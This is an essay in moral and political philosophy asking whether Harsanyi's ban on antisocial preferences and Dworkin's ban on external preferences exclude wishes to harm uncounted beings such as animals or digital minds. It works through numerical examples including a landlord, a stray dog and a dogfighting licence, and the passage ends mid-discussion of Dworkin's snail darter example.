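# Why preferences about uncounted beings escape the usual tests for excluding preferences

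## What does it mean to leave some preferences out of the sum?

Preference utilitarianism ranks policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. The best policy is the one with the highest total after adding up how much each person stands to gain or lose by their own lights. The problem is that a plain total counts nasty preferences like any others, including a sadist's desire for others to suffer and a bigot's desire for a minority to be gone.

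Two writers proposed tests for which preferences to leave out of the sum. The economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, which come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded external preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities that go to other people. Both were thinking about conflicts among people. It is much less clear how either test applies to a wish to hurt a being whose own preferences were never counted, such as an animal or a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer and might have experiences or interests).

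### The sum and its base

In symbols, the theory is short:

W = Σ uᵢ, for every i in B

The aggregation base, B, or just the base, is the set of individuals whose preferences go into the total. The letter i stands for any one of them, and uᵢ is that individual's utility, a number for how well a given policy satisfies their preferences. Σ means "add these up", and W is the resulting welfare total for the policy.

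The numbers must share a common unit. Harsanyi, whose essay on the subject appears in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, eds., 1982), inferred the strength of a preference from the risks a person will take to satisfy it. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 must value the win at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5. To compare one person's numbers with another's, Harsanyi relied on imagining oneself in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and asking how satisfied one would be. He also preferred the average to the sum, so he divided by n, the number of individuals in the society. Dividing can change the ranking of policies only if a policy changes n.

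The formula uses only people's utilities and ignores everything else about them. In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams compare people to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption, where only the contents matter.

Before adding anything up, someone has to decide who belongs in B and which of each member's preferences go into uᵢ. These two decisions are easy to confuse because both leave something out of W.

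Suppose Ann, a landlord, wants to evict her tenant Ben. Having the flat for herself is worth 6 to her, and because she hates Ben, enjoying his misery is worth another 3. Ben would lose 8. With both of them in the base and everything counted, the eviction scores 6 + 3 − 8 = 1, so Ben is evicted. If Ann's enjoyment of his misery does not count, the eviction scores 6 − 8 = −2, and Ben stays. Ann is still in the base, so her wish for the flat counts in full, as would her other innocent preferences. Taking Ben out of the base would be much more drastic, because it would exclude all his preferences at once, even the most innocent, without anyone having to find fault with any of them.

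A longer formula keeps the decisions apart. Treat each person's utility as a set of separate amounts, one per preference, and write sᵢₚ for what the policy gives individual i on preference p, with a minus sign for a loss:

W = Σᵢ Σₚ sᵢₚ, for every i in B and every p in Cᵢ

Cᵢ is the list of i's preferences that count. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's tests remove preferences from Cᵢ but do not change B. Real preferences cannot be separated this neatly (Ann may not know how much of her wish for the flat comes from hatred of Ben), but the formula shows that a being can drop out of the total in a way that no rule about Cᵢ controls.

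### Why anyone would filter preferences

Amartya Sen used the word "welfarism" for the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objected that welfarism requires us to weigh pleasures by their intensity alone, regardless of what people take pleasure in. He made the point more bluntly in another article that year, quoted in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), where he wrote that a welfarist must give "a person's enjoyment of food or shelter or personal liberty" the same weight as "his joy from torturing".

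Chang retells an example of Sen's that isolates the point. A society has two members, one poor and one rich. Under one policy, the government taxes the rich member and gives the money to the poor one. Under another, it lets the poor member, who is a sadist, torture the rich one. Each person ends up with the same utility under either policy. The poor member might go from 3 to 6, for example, and the rich member from 9 to 7. Both policies then raise the total from 12 to 13, so a welfarist has to call them equally good. Anyone who thinks the tax is better than the torture must be appealing to something besides the utilities.

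The set-up is artificial, but large numbers can cause the same sort of problem in a more familiar case. Bernard Williams, in an example that Chang also cites, imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find it disagreeable merely to know that a minority is present. If the minority is small and the prejudice severe, the total may well favour removing the minority, even though it counts their suffering at full weight.

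John Rawls held, in a passage of *A Theory of Justice* that Sen quotes, that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. Sen thought one could reject welfarism without going that far, because a person who merely disregards such pleasures, or gives them less weight, has already given it up.

The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for disregarding some preferences before adding up the rest. His *Laundering preferences* (1995) starts from much the same contrast as Sen, between feeding a starving person and indulging a sadist, but Goodin wanted to keep preferences as the basis of policy. The usual remedy is a system of rights, which protects people from certain things whatever the total. Goodin classed rights as output filters because they rule out options at the end of the decision. Input filters apply at the start. In his words, which Chang quotes, they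 "work by refusing to count certain classes of desires and preferences".

Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow a hostel for refugees. An output filter removes "no hostel" from the options, so residents with a sensible worry about the drains lose their chance to press it. An input filter keeps both options open and counts the worry about the drains, but leaves out the contempt for refugees. Goodin saw a second advantage in leaving out the contempt. A government that counts it as a reason has already shown the refugees disrespect, even if a right later blocks the result. Hardly any existing institutions work this way, as Goodin conceded, because a ballot paper does not record motives.

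Filtering preferences also requires a principle for deciding which ones to exclude. Goodin tried, as far as he could, to find that principle in people's own preferences. An addict may wish she had no craving, so leaving it out respects her own wishes. Neighbours may each be willing to stop meddling in the others' lives if the others do the same. His argument about sadists is odder. On his account, a sadist enjoys degrading somebody with a recognised dignity, so he needs public policy to keep upholding that dignity. If he got his way and the law came to treat people as beasts, kicking a man would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. Even if this is right about sadists, it gives no obvious reason to discount the wish to kick the dog.

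Laundering preferences differs from correcting mistaken ones, which many preference utilitarians also do. If a man wants to drink from a glass because he does not know it is poisoned, nobody should help him drink it. The standard fix is to count his idealised preference, which is what he would prefer if he were well informed and reasoning carefully. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes this as a feature of most versions of the theory and warns that different ways of idealising can give quite different answers. Harsanyi also idealised preferences but did not think this was enough. A sadist may know all the facts and still be a sadist, so Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences.

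Some utilitarians do not launder preferences at all. R. M. Hare gave even a sadist's desires weight in proportion to their strength, and Chang attributes similar positions to J. J. C. Smart and to Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell.

### Who is in the base

None of this settles who belongs in B, and utilitarians have given different answers. Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, drew the line at sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer thought sentience was the only defensible boundary, and that drawing the line at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour.

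That essay is about interests in general, but the later *Taking Life* (Singer, 2011) works out what follows if preferences are what count. Some animals are probably conscious without having any wishes about their own future. Killing such an animal instantly and painlessly thwarts nothing it wanted, whereas killing a being that wants to go on living does. So including an animal in the base means counting the preferences it has, which may be fewer than a person's. Singer also distinguishes the view that the good of every being a policy might bring into existence counts from the view that only the good of beings who will exist whatever we decide counts.

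An animal can have preferences without putting them into words. Tomasik argues that a mouse in pain has an implicit preference for the pain to stop, even if it has no thought of itself as a creature in pain. He is less sure how far to extend this idea. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees acts somewhat as if it wanted the room at that temperature, and he is willing to give it a weight so small that ten million thwarted thermostats would probably matter less than one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. On a view like this, membership in the base is a matter of degree.

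Harsanyi and Dworkin, by contrast, write of people. Harsanyi's formula covers the n individuals in a society, and he defends comparing their utilities by appealing to the fact that other people "share a common humanity with us". Dworkin, in a passage that Chang quotes, attributed utilitarianism's appeal to its giving the wishes of "each member of the community" the same weight as those of any other. The examples around these passages are voters, millionaires, minor officials and applicants to law school, so it is natural to infer a human base. But neither man states this as a rule, and one could, with some strain, call a dog an individual in a society or a member of the community.

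### Outsiders and the wish to harm them

An outsider is a being that others can harm or benefit but that is not in the base. If a town council surveys its residents about a proposed egg farm and adds up only their answers, the hens are outsiders. A being can be an outsider to one sum and not to another. Singer's base, for example, includes the hens. A stone is never an outsider, because nobody can harm or benefit it. Calling a being an outsider does not imply that leaving it out was justified.

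People's preferences can be bad for an outsider in two ways. A hostile preference is a preference that a being be harmed, for the sake of the harm. A boy has one if he chases the neighbour's cat with a stick because he likes to see it terrified. An exploitative preference is a preference for a benefit whose production harms a being, where the person has no wish for the harm. A shopper who wants cheap chicken has one if the low price depends on keeping the birds in misery.

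We can tell them apart by imagining the harm gone and everything else unchanged. If the shopper could buy the same chicken at the same price from a bird that lived well, she would lose nothing. Without the harm, the boy would lose the whole point of the chase. Some cases are mixed, since a hunter may want both the venison and the kill.

The cruel boys are a more vivid example, but the shopper may well matter more. As Singer observed, most people in industrial societies have their most direct contact with other species at mealtimes, and affordable meat depends on methods that confine animals in cramped conditions for their entire lives. Hardly any shoppers want animals to be confined this way, so a test for malice would exclude few of their preferences.

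Whether a filter removes a wish to harm a being outside the base may depend on the filter's criterion. In another case, Ann wants to drive off a stray dog that sleeps in her yard, both because she would like the space and because she would enjoy the dog's misery. The dog's loss is left out of the total because the dog is not in the base, but Ann is, so her preference for its misery counts unless a filter removes it. A filter based only on her motive might well remove it, but one designed to protect members of the base from each other might not, since the dog is not a member.

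## Does Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences cover cruelty to an uncounted being?

Harsanyi argued for excluding antisocial preferences in two short paragraphs of an essay first published in 1977 and reprinted in the Sen and Williams volume. Ann's pleasure in the stray dog's misery looks like the kind of preference he wanted to keep out of the total, but his reasons may not apply when nobody has counted the victim. Whether they do depends on what he thought was wrong with malicious preferences, and his wording allows two answers.

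### Correcting preferences before banning any

Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone is that person's own wants and preferences, a principle he called preference autonomy. Taken literally, it would oblige us to help other people satisfy even their silliest wants. He therefore distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions strong enough to interfere with rational choice. True preferences are his version of idealised preferences, which also require the person to be in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He counted only true preferences in social utility. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later renamed them informed preferences.

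Correcting mistakes will get rid of some cruelty. Ann may hate the dog because she thinks it killed her cat, when a fox did. Harsanyi also describes how someone who resented a bad teacher can, many years later, resent a stranger with the same accent. A child who was once bitten might similarly grow up hating all dogs. Harsanyi refused to count preferences that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable, and a boy who torments cats only to impress his friends may have a preference of this sort. These corrections work equally well whether or not the victim is in the base, because they concern errors made by the person who has the preference.

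Harsanyi conceded, though, that antisocial preferences such as cruelty may well be true preferences by his definition. More information might even strengthen them, since a sadist who learns that fish feel pain has a new reason to hurt fish.

Harsanyi therefore needed a second operation to exclude antisocial preferences. According to Chang, Harsanyi's 1977 book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations* has a "corrected utility function", which deals with mistakes, and a "censored utility function", which leaves out antisocial preferences. We may correct someone's preferences if we think he would approve once he knew about the mistake. Nobody expects a sadist to approve of the censoring, so its justification can't come from his own preferences. Harsanyi could accept that the sadist gains by his own standards when he gets his way, because censoring only stops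 this gain from counting towards the good of society.

### The argument for the ban

Harsanyi holds that, in utilitarian theory, all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. If X wants help in hurting Y out of sheer sadism, ill will or malice, he argues, no amount of goodwill towards X could oblige anyone to help. Utilitarian ethics, he says, makes "all of us members of the same moral community". A malicious person remains a member, but the part of his personality that harbours the hostile feelings is excluded and has no claim to be considered when we define social utility.

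This takes Harsanyi from the claim that nobody has a duty to help X to the stronger claim that X's malice has no weight. The first claim supports the second because, in a utilitarian sum, any preference with some weight gives everyone some reason to satisfy it, and that reason is decisive if nothing weighs against it. If malice can never create any obligation, its weight must be zero.

It is harder to see why goodwill towards X should not extend to helping him hurt Y, since goodwill usually involves wanting people to get what they want, and X wants Y to be hurt. Goodwill towards Y does not fully explain the limit, because a plain sum already subtracts Y's loss, and a big enough gain for X would outweigh it. By "no amount", Harsanyi must have meant that X's malice is left out of the sum altogether, either because its target is a fellow member of the community or because of the kind of feeling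 it is. He did not separate these explanations, and he had no need to, because in his example the target is a person and the feeling is malice.

### A wrong against a fellow member

On a relational reading, a preference is antisocial because of whom it targets. Members of the community owe one another goodwill, and X cannot appeal to that goodwill to get another member hurt.

Most of the wording favours this reading. Harsanyi set out to explain our commitments "to other people", he described Y as a "third person", and "antisocial" itself suggests an offence against a society. The word "community" is the strongest evidence. If only the nastiness of X's feelings mattered, Harsanyi could have based the ban on goodwill alone, without mentioning community. His penalty for malice is also a partial loss of membership, which makes most sense as a response to someone who has turned against the other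 members. Elsewhere in the essay, he defined ethics as a theory of rational behaviour in the service of society's common interests, and his impartial observer empathises with "individual members of society".

If we replace Y with the stray dog, the argument fails. Ann has not turned against any member of the community, so there is no reason to deny her a hearing, and her pleasure in the dog's misery counts in full.

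If "all of us" means every being that can suffer, the dog is a member of the community, but its own preferences then belong in the base. Harsanyi tied membership to having a claim to a hearing, which is why the hostile part of a person loses both together. A dog that was a full member would therefore have that claim too. Many utilitarians would welcome this result. *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals*, an online guide, attributes to utilitarians in general the view that all and only sentient beings matter morally for their own sakes. But this reading protects the dog by counting it, so it does nothing for a being that remains an outsider.

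### A fault in the feeling itself

On an attitude reading, the ill will behind a preference disqualifies it, whoever the victim is. The best evidence is the sentence that introduces the ban, where Harsanyi lists sadism, envy, resentment and malice without saying who their targets have to be. People can certainly be sadistic or malicious towards animals. (Envy and resentment are more at home among people who compare themselves with one another, so even the list does not point entirely one way.)

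The premise about goodwill can also exclude malicious preferences without the premise about community. If morality rests on goodwill, a person who acts from ill will cannot appeal to it. It sounds just as plausible that no amount of goodwill towards Ann could oblige anyone to help her hurt a dog out of malice.

The 1977 book gives this reading some further support. Chang reports that antisocial preferences are censored because an ideal observer would have no "moral sympathy" for them, a reason that concerns the preferences and doesn't mention the victim. Chang takes Harsanyi to mean that only preferences consistent with universal beneficence can oblige others to satisfy them. A wish to torment a dog fails that test if "universal" includes dogs. But it may not include them, since Chang's own ideal observer is committed to equal concern and respect for all persons.

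The attitude reading can answer the objection that it bans too much. A man may hate his lawnmower, which never starts, and look forward to smashing it. It would be silly to leave his pleasure out of the total just because it involves some ill will. The distinction between manifest and true preferences explains why the ban doesn't apply to him. If he thinks the mower will suffer, learning the truth will leave him with no such suffering to enjoy. If he already knows that it feels nothing, he is frustrated rather than sadistic. Ann's malice survives the correction of false beliefs because the dog really does suffer, so the ban still excludes it.

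Someone who enjoys tormenting a digital mind is a harder case, because we may not know whether he is more like Ann or the man with the mower. Harsanyi admitted that we can only work out another person's informed preferences from the best information we have ourselves, and that people with different information will reach different answers. Two observers who disagree about whether the digital mind can suffer could therefore apply the same ban and disagree about whether the man has any sadism to exclude.

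On balance, the relational reading fits the argument better, because the moral community plays very little part in the argument under the attitude reading. The attitude reading may still be closer to what Harsanyi would have said about the dog if asked.

### Why the choice of reading matters so much for the dog

The essay also contains a formal derivation of utilitarianism, and it shows how much the dog has riding on the ban. One of Harsanyi's axioms is a version of the Pareto principle. If at least one individual personally prefers A to B, and no individual has the opposite preference, then A is morally preferable to B. Harsanyi called this "very weak and hardly objectionable". Together with two axioms about rationality, it yields a weighted sum:

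W = Σ aⱼUⱼ, with every aⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ is the weight on individual j's utility. A fourth axiom, which requires equal treatment of individuals, makes all the weights equal. Harsanyi used "personal preferences" more broadly than Dworkin did, to mean all the preferences that guide a person's everyday behaviour, including concern for family and friends. They also include malice until Harsanyi applies his ban on antisocial preferences.

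If Ann wants Ben to suffer, Ben will want the opposite, so the Pareto axiom implies nothing about the two of them, and someone has to weigh her gain against his loss. But if Ann wants the dog to suffer and nobody else in town minds either way, nobody in the base has an opposing preference. The axiom then implies that tormenting the dog is morally better than leaving it alone. Harsanyi did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his axiom unless the ban has already removed Ann's preference. Even without the ban, Ben has some protection because his own preferences are in the total, but the dog lacks this protection.

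Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, so he would have asked which general rule about stray dogs would produce the most social utility if everybody followed it, rather than judging Ann's act on its own. But the dog's suffering would still not count, because the rule has to maximise the same total, which excludes the dog. The benefits that Harsanyi expected from firm rules also go to people who know about them. Someone who can rely on a promise, for example, will do a favour now in return for a reward later. A dog cannot make plans based on a rule against throwing stones at it. Harsanyi also gave some weight to people's liking for freedom from burdensome moral standards, which would count slightly against having the rule.

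### What Harsanyi wrote about animals

Neither the essay nor the later paper discusses how people should treat animals. The essay mentions fish only as food, when Harsanyi warns that someone who dislikes sea food should not use his own distaste to judge how much a fish eater enjoys a meal. The later paper uses caviar similarly. Any claim about his view of cruelty to animals based on these two texts would be guesswork.

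Some of what Harsanyi wrote does bear on whether an animal could be a member of the community. To compare one person's satisfaction with another's, he relied on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. He pointed out that we also rely on this assumption whenever we credit other people with feelings, since we cannot observe those feelings directly. Somebody who looks human could conceivably be an unfeeling robot, but Harsanyi thought we had no justification for treating him as one without overwhelming evidence. A dog is much less like us, but it is similar enough that the same reasoning gives some support to the belief that a yelping dog is in pain.

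In the later paper, Harsanyi argued that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures with no desire for company, even if they understood how useful it was to have others around. The creatures are imaginary and his point was about human goods, but the reasoning suggests that what is good for any creature, human or not, depends on its own desires. But he also allowed someone's preferences to be evaluated only by that person's own informed preferences and by "other people's morally protected interests", and Ann's taste for the dog's misery could satisfy both standards.

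Other welfare economists have left the matter open more explicitly. In a footnote to a discussion of welfarism, Ng (1990) set aside the question of whether "non-human sentients like animals" belong to the relevant set of individuals, and one can accept the formula without answering that question.

### The missing theory of legitimate interests

Harsanyi knew that his ban was not a complete theory. In a footnote he mentioned Leonard Nelson, a German neo-Kantian philosopher and utilitarian, who argued that we have a moral obligation to respect only legitimate personal interests. As Harsanyi reported the theory, excluding antisocial preferences is a special case of disregarding illegitimate interests, but Nelson offered no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi thought that a really satisfactory theory of this distinction would be a major step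 forward for utilitarian moral philosophy, and he left it for another occasion.

Such a theory might have settled whether X's wish is illegitimate because of his malice or because of Y's standing. Some economists have looked to the law for an answer. Chang cites George Stigler, who suggested in 1970 that a criminal's gain is not a gain to society when society has branded it as illicit. This test would exclude the pleasure of beating a dog where doing so is a crime, but would count it where doing so is legal, even in a calculation about whether to make it a crime. So the law cannot be the criterion if we are using the total to help decide what the law should be.

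Nelson's category could also cover more than malice, which matters for the shopper who wants cheap chicken. Harsanyi accepted that people's personal preferences normally favour themselves, their families and their friends over strangers, so lack of concern alone is not antisocial. The shopper's preference therefore survives the 1977 ban on either reading. (By 1988, as Chang notes, Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.) The 1977 ban would also allow her preference for a cheap shirt from a sweatshop, though the total includes the seamstress's misery but not the hens'.

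## Does Dworkin's ban on external preferences cover wishes about uncounted beings?

Dworkin excluded external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, to secure fairness among the people in the base. His arguments do very little for the stray dog, which is outside the base, and may even make its position worse. His test still looks better suited to the dog's case than Harsanyi's does, because it depends on whose life a preference is about, not on malice. It excludes external preferences whether they come from hatred, love or a political theory. Ann's pleasure in the dog's misery is about what happens to someone other than Ann, so it seems to belong with the preferences Dworkin excluded.

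### The two law schools

Dworkin set out the test in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 and reused the passage the next year in *Taking Rights Seriously*. He was comparing two men whom law schools had rejected. The University of Texas turned Sweatt down in 1945 because state law reserved the school for whites. The University of Washington turned DeFunis down in 1970, although it would have admitted him with the same grades and test scores if he had belonged to one of the minorities it favoured. Dworkin thought Texas had wronged Sweatt but Washington had not wronged DeFunis. But Texas, too, could claim to be serving the general welfare. Most people in postwar Texas probably wanted segregated law schools, and Dworkin thought it plausible that their preferences outweighed the opposing ones even after allowing for how strongly each side felt.

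His solution was to distinguish preferences by what they were about. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and an external preference is for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. Someone who favours a policy may have either or both. A white applicant may want segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, which is personal, and because he has contempt for black people, which is external. In the book, as Chang quotes it, Dworkin concluded that "the only defensible form of utilitarianism" would count personal preferences and ignore external ones.

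Some preferences are hard to classify as personal or external. A white student's wish for white classmates sounds personal because it concerns his own company, but he may have it only because he despises black people. Dworkin called such a preference parasitic on external ones. He thought that where prejudice is widespread, nobody can separate the personal preferences from the external ones, so no utilitarian argument for putting the minority at a disadvantage can be fair.

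Whether the definition covers the dog depends on what "others" and "goods" mean. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, took external preferences to be preferences about how far other persons' preferences should be satisfied. On that reading, Ann's wish for the dog's misery is not external. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a good. If getting one's way about other people's lives is itself a good, every external preference is also a personal one. Dworkin must therefore have had something narrower in mind, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

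A generous reader could count a dog as an "other" and freedom from torment as a good, in which case the ban covers Ann's wish. We can't tell from the wording alone whether this reading is right. As with Harsanyi, we have to ask whether the reasons for the ban still apply when the victim is a dog.

### Counting someone twice

Dworkin started from a right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same concern and respect as anyone else. This need not mean an equal share. A parent with one dying child and one uncomfortable child does not show them equal concern by flipping a coin for the last dose of medicine. Preference utilitarianism seems to honour the right, because a person's chance of getting his way depends on how much he wants something and how many others want it too, not on whether his neighbours think well of him. But if external preferences are counted, his chance depends on their opinion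 of him as well.

In one of Dworkin's examples, with numbers added here, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim and fifty want to see plays. Another twenty neither swim nor go to the theatre, but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. All these preferences are equally strong. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if the twenty admirers count, and the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if they don't. Dworkin called counting the admirers a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from those of people who are pleased for them.

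The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this is a mistake. The twenty admirers are twenty more people, each with his own preference, and each preference enters the sum once. Excluding those preferences undercounts the people who hold them, so it is they who are not treated as equals. C. Edwin Baker had made much the same complaint the year before, and Chang quotes his term for the exclusion, "half counting".

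In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin answered that preferences are not like votes. Someone who casts his only vote for another person's benefit has used it up, and he could fairly complain if officials threw it away. But someone who admires athletes can report that preference without weakening his wish for a quieter street. Both preferences are counted, so he has more influence over the total than someone who reports only the second. Dworkin did not insist on the phrase "double counting", which he said he had used to summarise his argument, not to make it. Chang also thinks the phrase cannot support the argument, because counting an external preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it should not count.

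Even if we accept the phrase, it does not fit the case of the dog. In the case of the flat, the total already included Ben's loss of 8, and Ann's hatred added another 3 against him that had nothing to do with her need for space. The total includes nothing for the dog, so it has no vote for Ann to outweigh with a second vote of her own. Her pleasure does not reinforce anyone else's wish for the yard either, so the sum counts one person's preference once.

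The same reasoning also allows kind preferences. If a neighbour wants the dog to have a meal, nobody can object that her preference counts the dog's hunger twice, because the total doesn't otherwise include it.

The more serious complaint behind the phrase is that nobody's prospects should depend on other people's esteem. In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin described this as not being "subservient or beholden" to one's fellow citizens. He also observed that the targets of external preferences may be unable to develop external preferences of their own to offset them. Both points seem to apply especially strongly to a stray dog. It is entirely beholden to whoever likes it, and if it did form a view about Ann's share of the town's resources, nobody would count that view. But all of this would still be true if Ann bore the dog no ill will and merely wanted her yard back. The dog is beholden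 because it is absent from the base, and removing Ann's malice from the sum does not change that.

### Sarah's admirers and the Nazi

The phrase was meant to summarise an argument about consistency. Dworkin imagined a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah. A constitution that gave her preferences twice the weight of anyone else's would be plainly unfair. This community's constitution is neutral and gives everyone's preferences equal weight. But Sarah's admirers strongly want hers to count double, and they are unhappy whenever she gets less than double weight would give her. If officials count that unhappiness, Sarah ends up with much more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution works much like the unfair one.

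The obvious utilitarian reply is that Sarah's admirers will be disappointed, and that disappointment counts whatever its cause. A utilitarian can say this without agreeing with the admirers.

Dworkin thought this too quick. He gave the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian can be neutral between someone who likes poetry and someone who likes push-pin, an old children's game, since utilitarianism gives neither a weaker claim. He can't be neutral about the Nazi, because his own theory gives everyone's preferences equal weight. He must therefore hold that the Nazi is wrong about justice and that officials should oppose him. If he also counts the Nazi's preference, he has a duty both to defeat the Nazi's theory and to help fulfil that preference as energetically as any other. Dworkin thought the same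 of Sarah's admirers, even if they act from affection and have no theory, because their wish is also about how much each person's preferences should weigh. He concluded that a utilitarian must leave out all such political preferences, formal and informal.

Dworkin allowed one way to escape the contradiction, which is to offer utilitarianism only as a method for choosing a constitution among people who hold different political theories. The Nazi's preference could then have equal weight. But most utilitarians claim to have a full theory of justice, so they cannot use this escape.

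Several critics have doubted that there is a contradiction. Chang argues that a utilitarian can think a theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still believe he should count the preferences of those who persist in it. He is in an awkward position, since like a political pollster he asks what people believe when he ought to ask what is true, but he isn't being inconsistent. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if the Nazi's theory did win the count, its justification would be utilitarian, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim to have the truth about justice. These objections seem right about the logic, but Dworkin still has a strong point about fairness, so it is worth asking what his argument would do for the dog if it worked.

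A utilitarian whose base contains all the people in town and nobody else believes that their preferences have equal weight, and that nothing outside the base has any weight of its own. Ann disputes neither belief. She wants the dog to suffer, but she doesn't want any person's preferences to weigh more or less than another's, and the theory gives the dog no claim that her wish could violate. So the utilitarian has no duty to defeat her preference, and he has to treat a preference for tormenting the dog as he treats a preference for push-pin.

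Ann does not contradict the utilitarian, even though counting her pleasure turns the frustration of the dog's wants into a gain and so gives those wants a weight below zero. The Nazi and Sarah's admirers wanted to change the shares of people who were entitled to equal ones, but the utilitarian in this example never set a share for the dog. He treats the dog's condition as one more thing that people have tastes about, like the state of a lawn.

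A fanatic who thinks that dogs deserve to suffer is different, because he believes that justice requires their suffering whatever people want, and the utilitarian has to reject that belief. So Dworkin's argument excludes a cruel preference only if it rests on a doctrine rather than a taste. Most people who are cruel to dogs probably have no such doctrine, so their preferences would still count.

### How the argument can turn against the dog

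Ruth agrees with Singer that equal interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species. Unlike Ann, she contradicts the utilitarian who counts only people, because she thinks he has left most of the relevant beings out of the base, so he must consider her theory false. By Dworkin's reasoning, he cannot try to defeat her theory and also count the wishes she has because of it. He must therefore exclude her wish that people leave the dog alone, insofar as it rests on her theory, but he still counts Ann's wish to torment the dog.

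This could reverse a decision. Suppose the town is deciding whether to license a dogfighting pit. Ten people would enjoy the fights, at 5 each, and sixty people who share Ruth's theory oppose them, at 2 each. If all these preferences count, the pit scores 50 − 120 = −70, and the town refuses the licence. If the opponents' preferences are excluded, it scores 50, and the pit opens. Dworkin never drew this conclusion and would surely have disliked it, but it follows from applying his argument to a sum that leaves dogs out.

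Real opponents of dogfighting have mixed motives, so the argument excludes only some of their preferences. It gives no reason to ignore someone who is simply fond of dogs or who would be kept awake by the noise, because neither preference depends on a theory about who counts. Distress that depends on a moral conviction is easier to exclude. Dworkin refused to count the pain or disgust people feel at their neighbours' dirty books when it comes from believing that pornography is demeaning. A utilitarian who treats dogfighting the same way would also discount the distress of people who are upset because they believe dogs matter.

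The argument depends on who is in the base. If dogs are in it, Ruth's view is ordinary utilitarianism, and someone who wants them to have less because they are dogs is in the same position as the Nazi. The argument works just as well for a wicked base. A self-described utilitarian who left Jews out could dismiss the liberals' objections as preferences based on a rival theory. Dworkin would have rejected that base at once because Jews are entitled to equal concern. He would have been right, but that entitlement is a premise of the argument from contradiction, so the argument cannot establish it. People may also be left out of the base in less extreme ways. Regan deliberately set aside how a government should treat people who are not its citizens, although he called the issue genuine and significant.

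### Arguing for the dog without counting heads

Dworkin's best defence against the charge that he silences Ruth is his reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books in July 1976. He distinguished what he called an ideal argument, in which an official defends a policy because equality is a civic virtue, from a utilitarian argument based on external preferences, in which the official defends it because most people prefer equality. He objected only to treating the popularity of external preferences as a reason, not to the preferences themselves, and he remarked that nobody could be a liberal without having some.

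So Ruth can still argue that the dogs' suffering matters, but she can't offer the number of people who agree with her as evidence. Dworkin made the same point about the 1967 repeal of England's laws against homosexual relationships. Hart had raised the repeal as a counterexample because the disinterested preferences of liberals seemed to have tipped the balance. Dworkin replied that the liberals had appealed to justice, and that their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted the reform. Similarly, if Ruth is right about dogs, the case against the pit is just as strong without counting her sixty supporters.

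This answers the charge about Ruth but does little about the pit. If her argument succeeds, it changes the theory, either by bringing dogs into the base or by protecting them with a right that holds whatever the total. Until officials accept it, their sum includes the spectators' enjoyment and leaves out her conviction. The spectators need no argument, because nobody has to justify a taste. Sweatt was in a much better position, because his own wish to study law would still have been in the total even if officials had ignored every liberal in Texas.

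Dworkin's critics also wondered how much of ordinary politics could continue if external preferences were excluded. Regan thought that almost every law in a large democracy passes in response to external preferences, and that most minimum-wage laws depend on support from people they do not directly affect. Laws against cruelty to animals must be the extreme case, since none of the beneficiaries can vote. Dworkin did not want to stop people from voting on external preferences, and he expressly defended voting for foreign aid and for conservation for later generations. The town could therefore still vote to ban the pit. But an official weighing the ban could not count its popularity in its favor, although he could count the spectators' enjoyment against it.

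Two less demanding ways to bring Ruth's preference back have the drawback of admitting someone else's too. If Chang is right that a utilitarian can consistently count preferences based on false theories, Ruth's preference can count, but so can the Nazi's. Baker, whose proposal Chang describes in a footnote, would have excluded external preferences only when they deny the inherent equality or worth of persons. Neither Ruth nor Ann denies the worth of any person, so both their preferences would count.

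### Charles, the snail darter and an enemy of fish

In *What Is Equality?*, another essay of the same year, Dworkin (1981) divided preferences into three groups instead of two. Political preferences are about how the community's goods, resources and opportunities should go to others, and include both theories of justice and simple favouritism. Personal preferences are about one's own experiences or situation. Impersonal preferences are about things other than one's own or other people's lives or situations, such as the progress of science, which someone may care deeply about without expecting to contribute to it or to know anyone who will. Dworkin allowed that the groups might overlap and that some preferences might fit none of them. Read literally, though, the definition of impersonal preferences includes a preference about a fish, because a fish's life is neither one's own nor another person's.

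In one of Dworkin's examples, Charles hopes that no distinctive species will ever become extinct, because he believes the world goes worse whenever a species disappears. He does not enjoy looking at rare animals, and he isn't thinking of people who do. He would much rather give up a very useful dam than lose a fish called the snail darter, but the dam goes ahead after the usual political process. Charles is so disappointed, and cares so little about anything else, that only a vast sum of public money could bring his welfare back to the general level.

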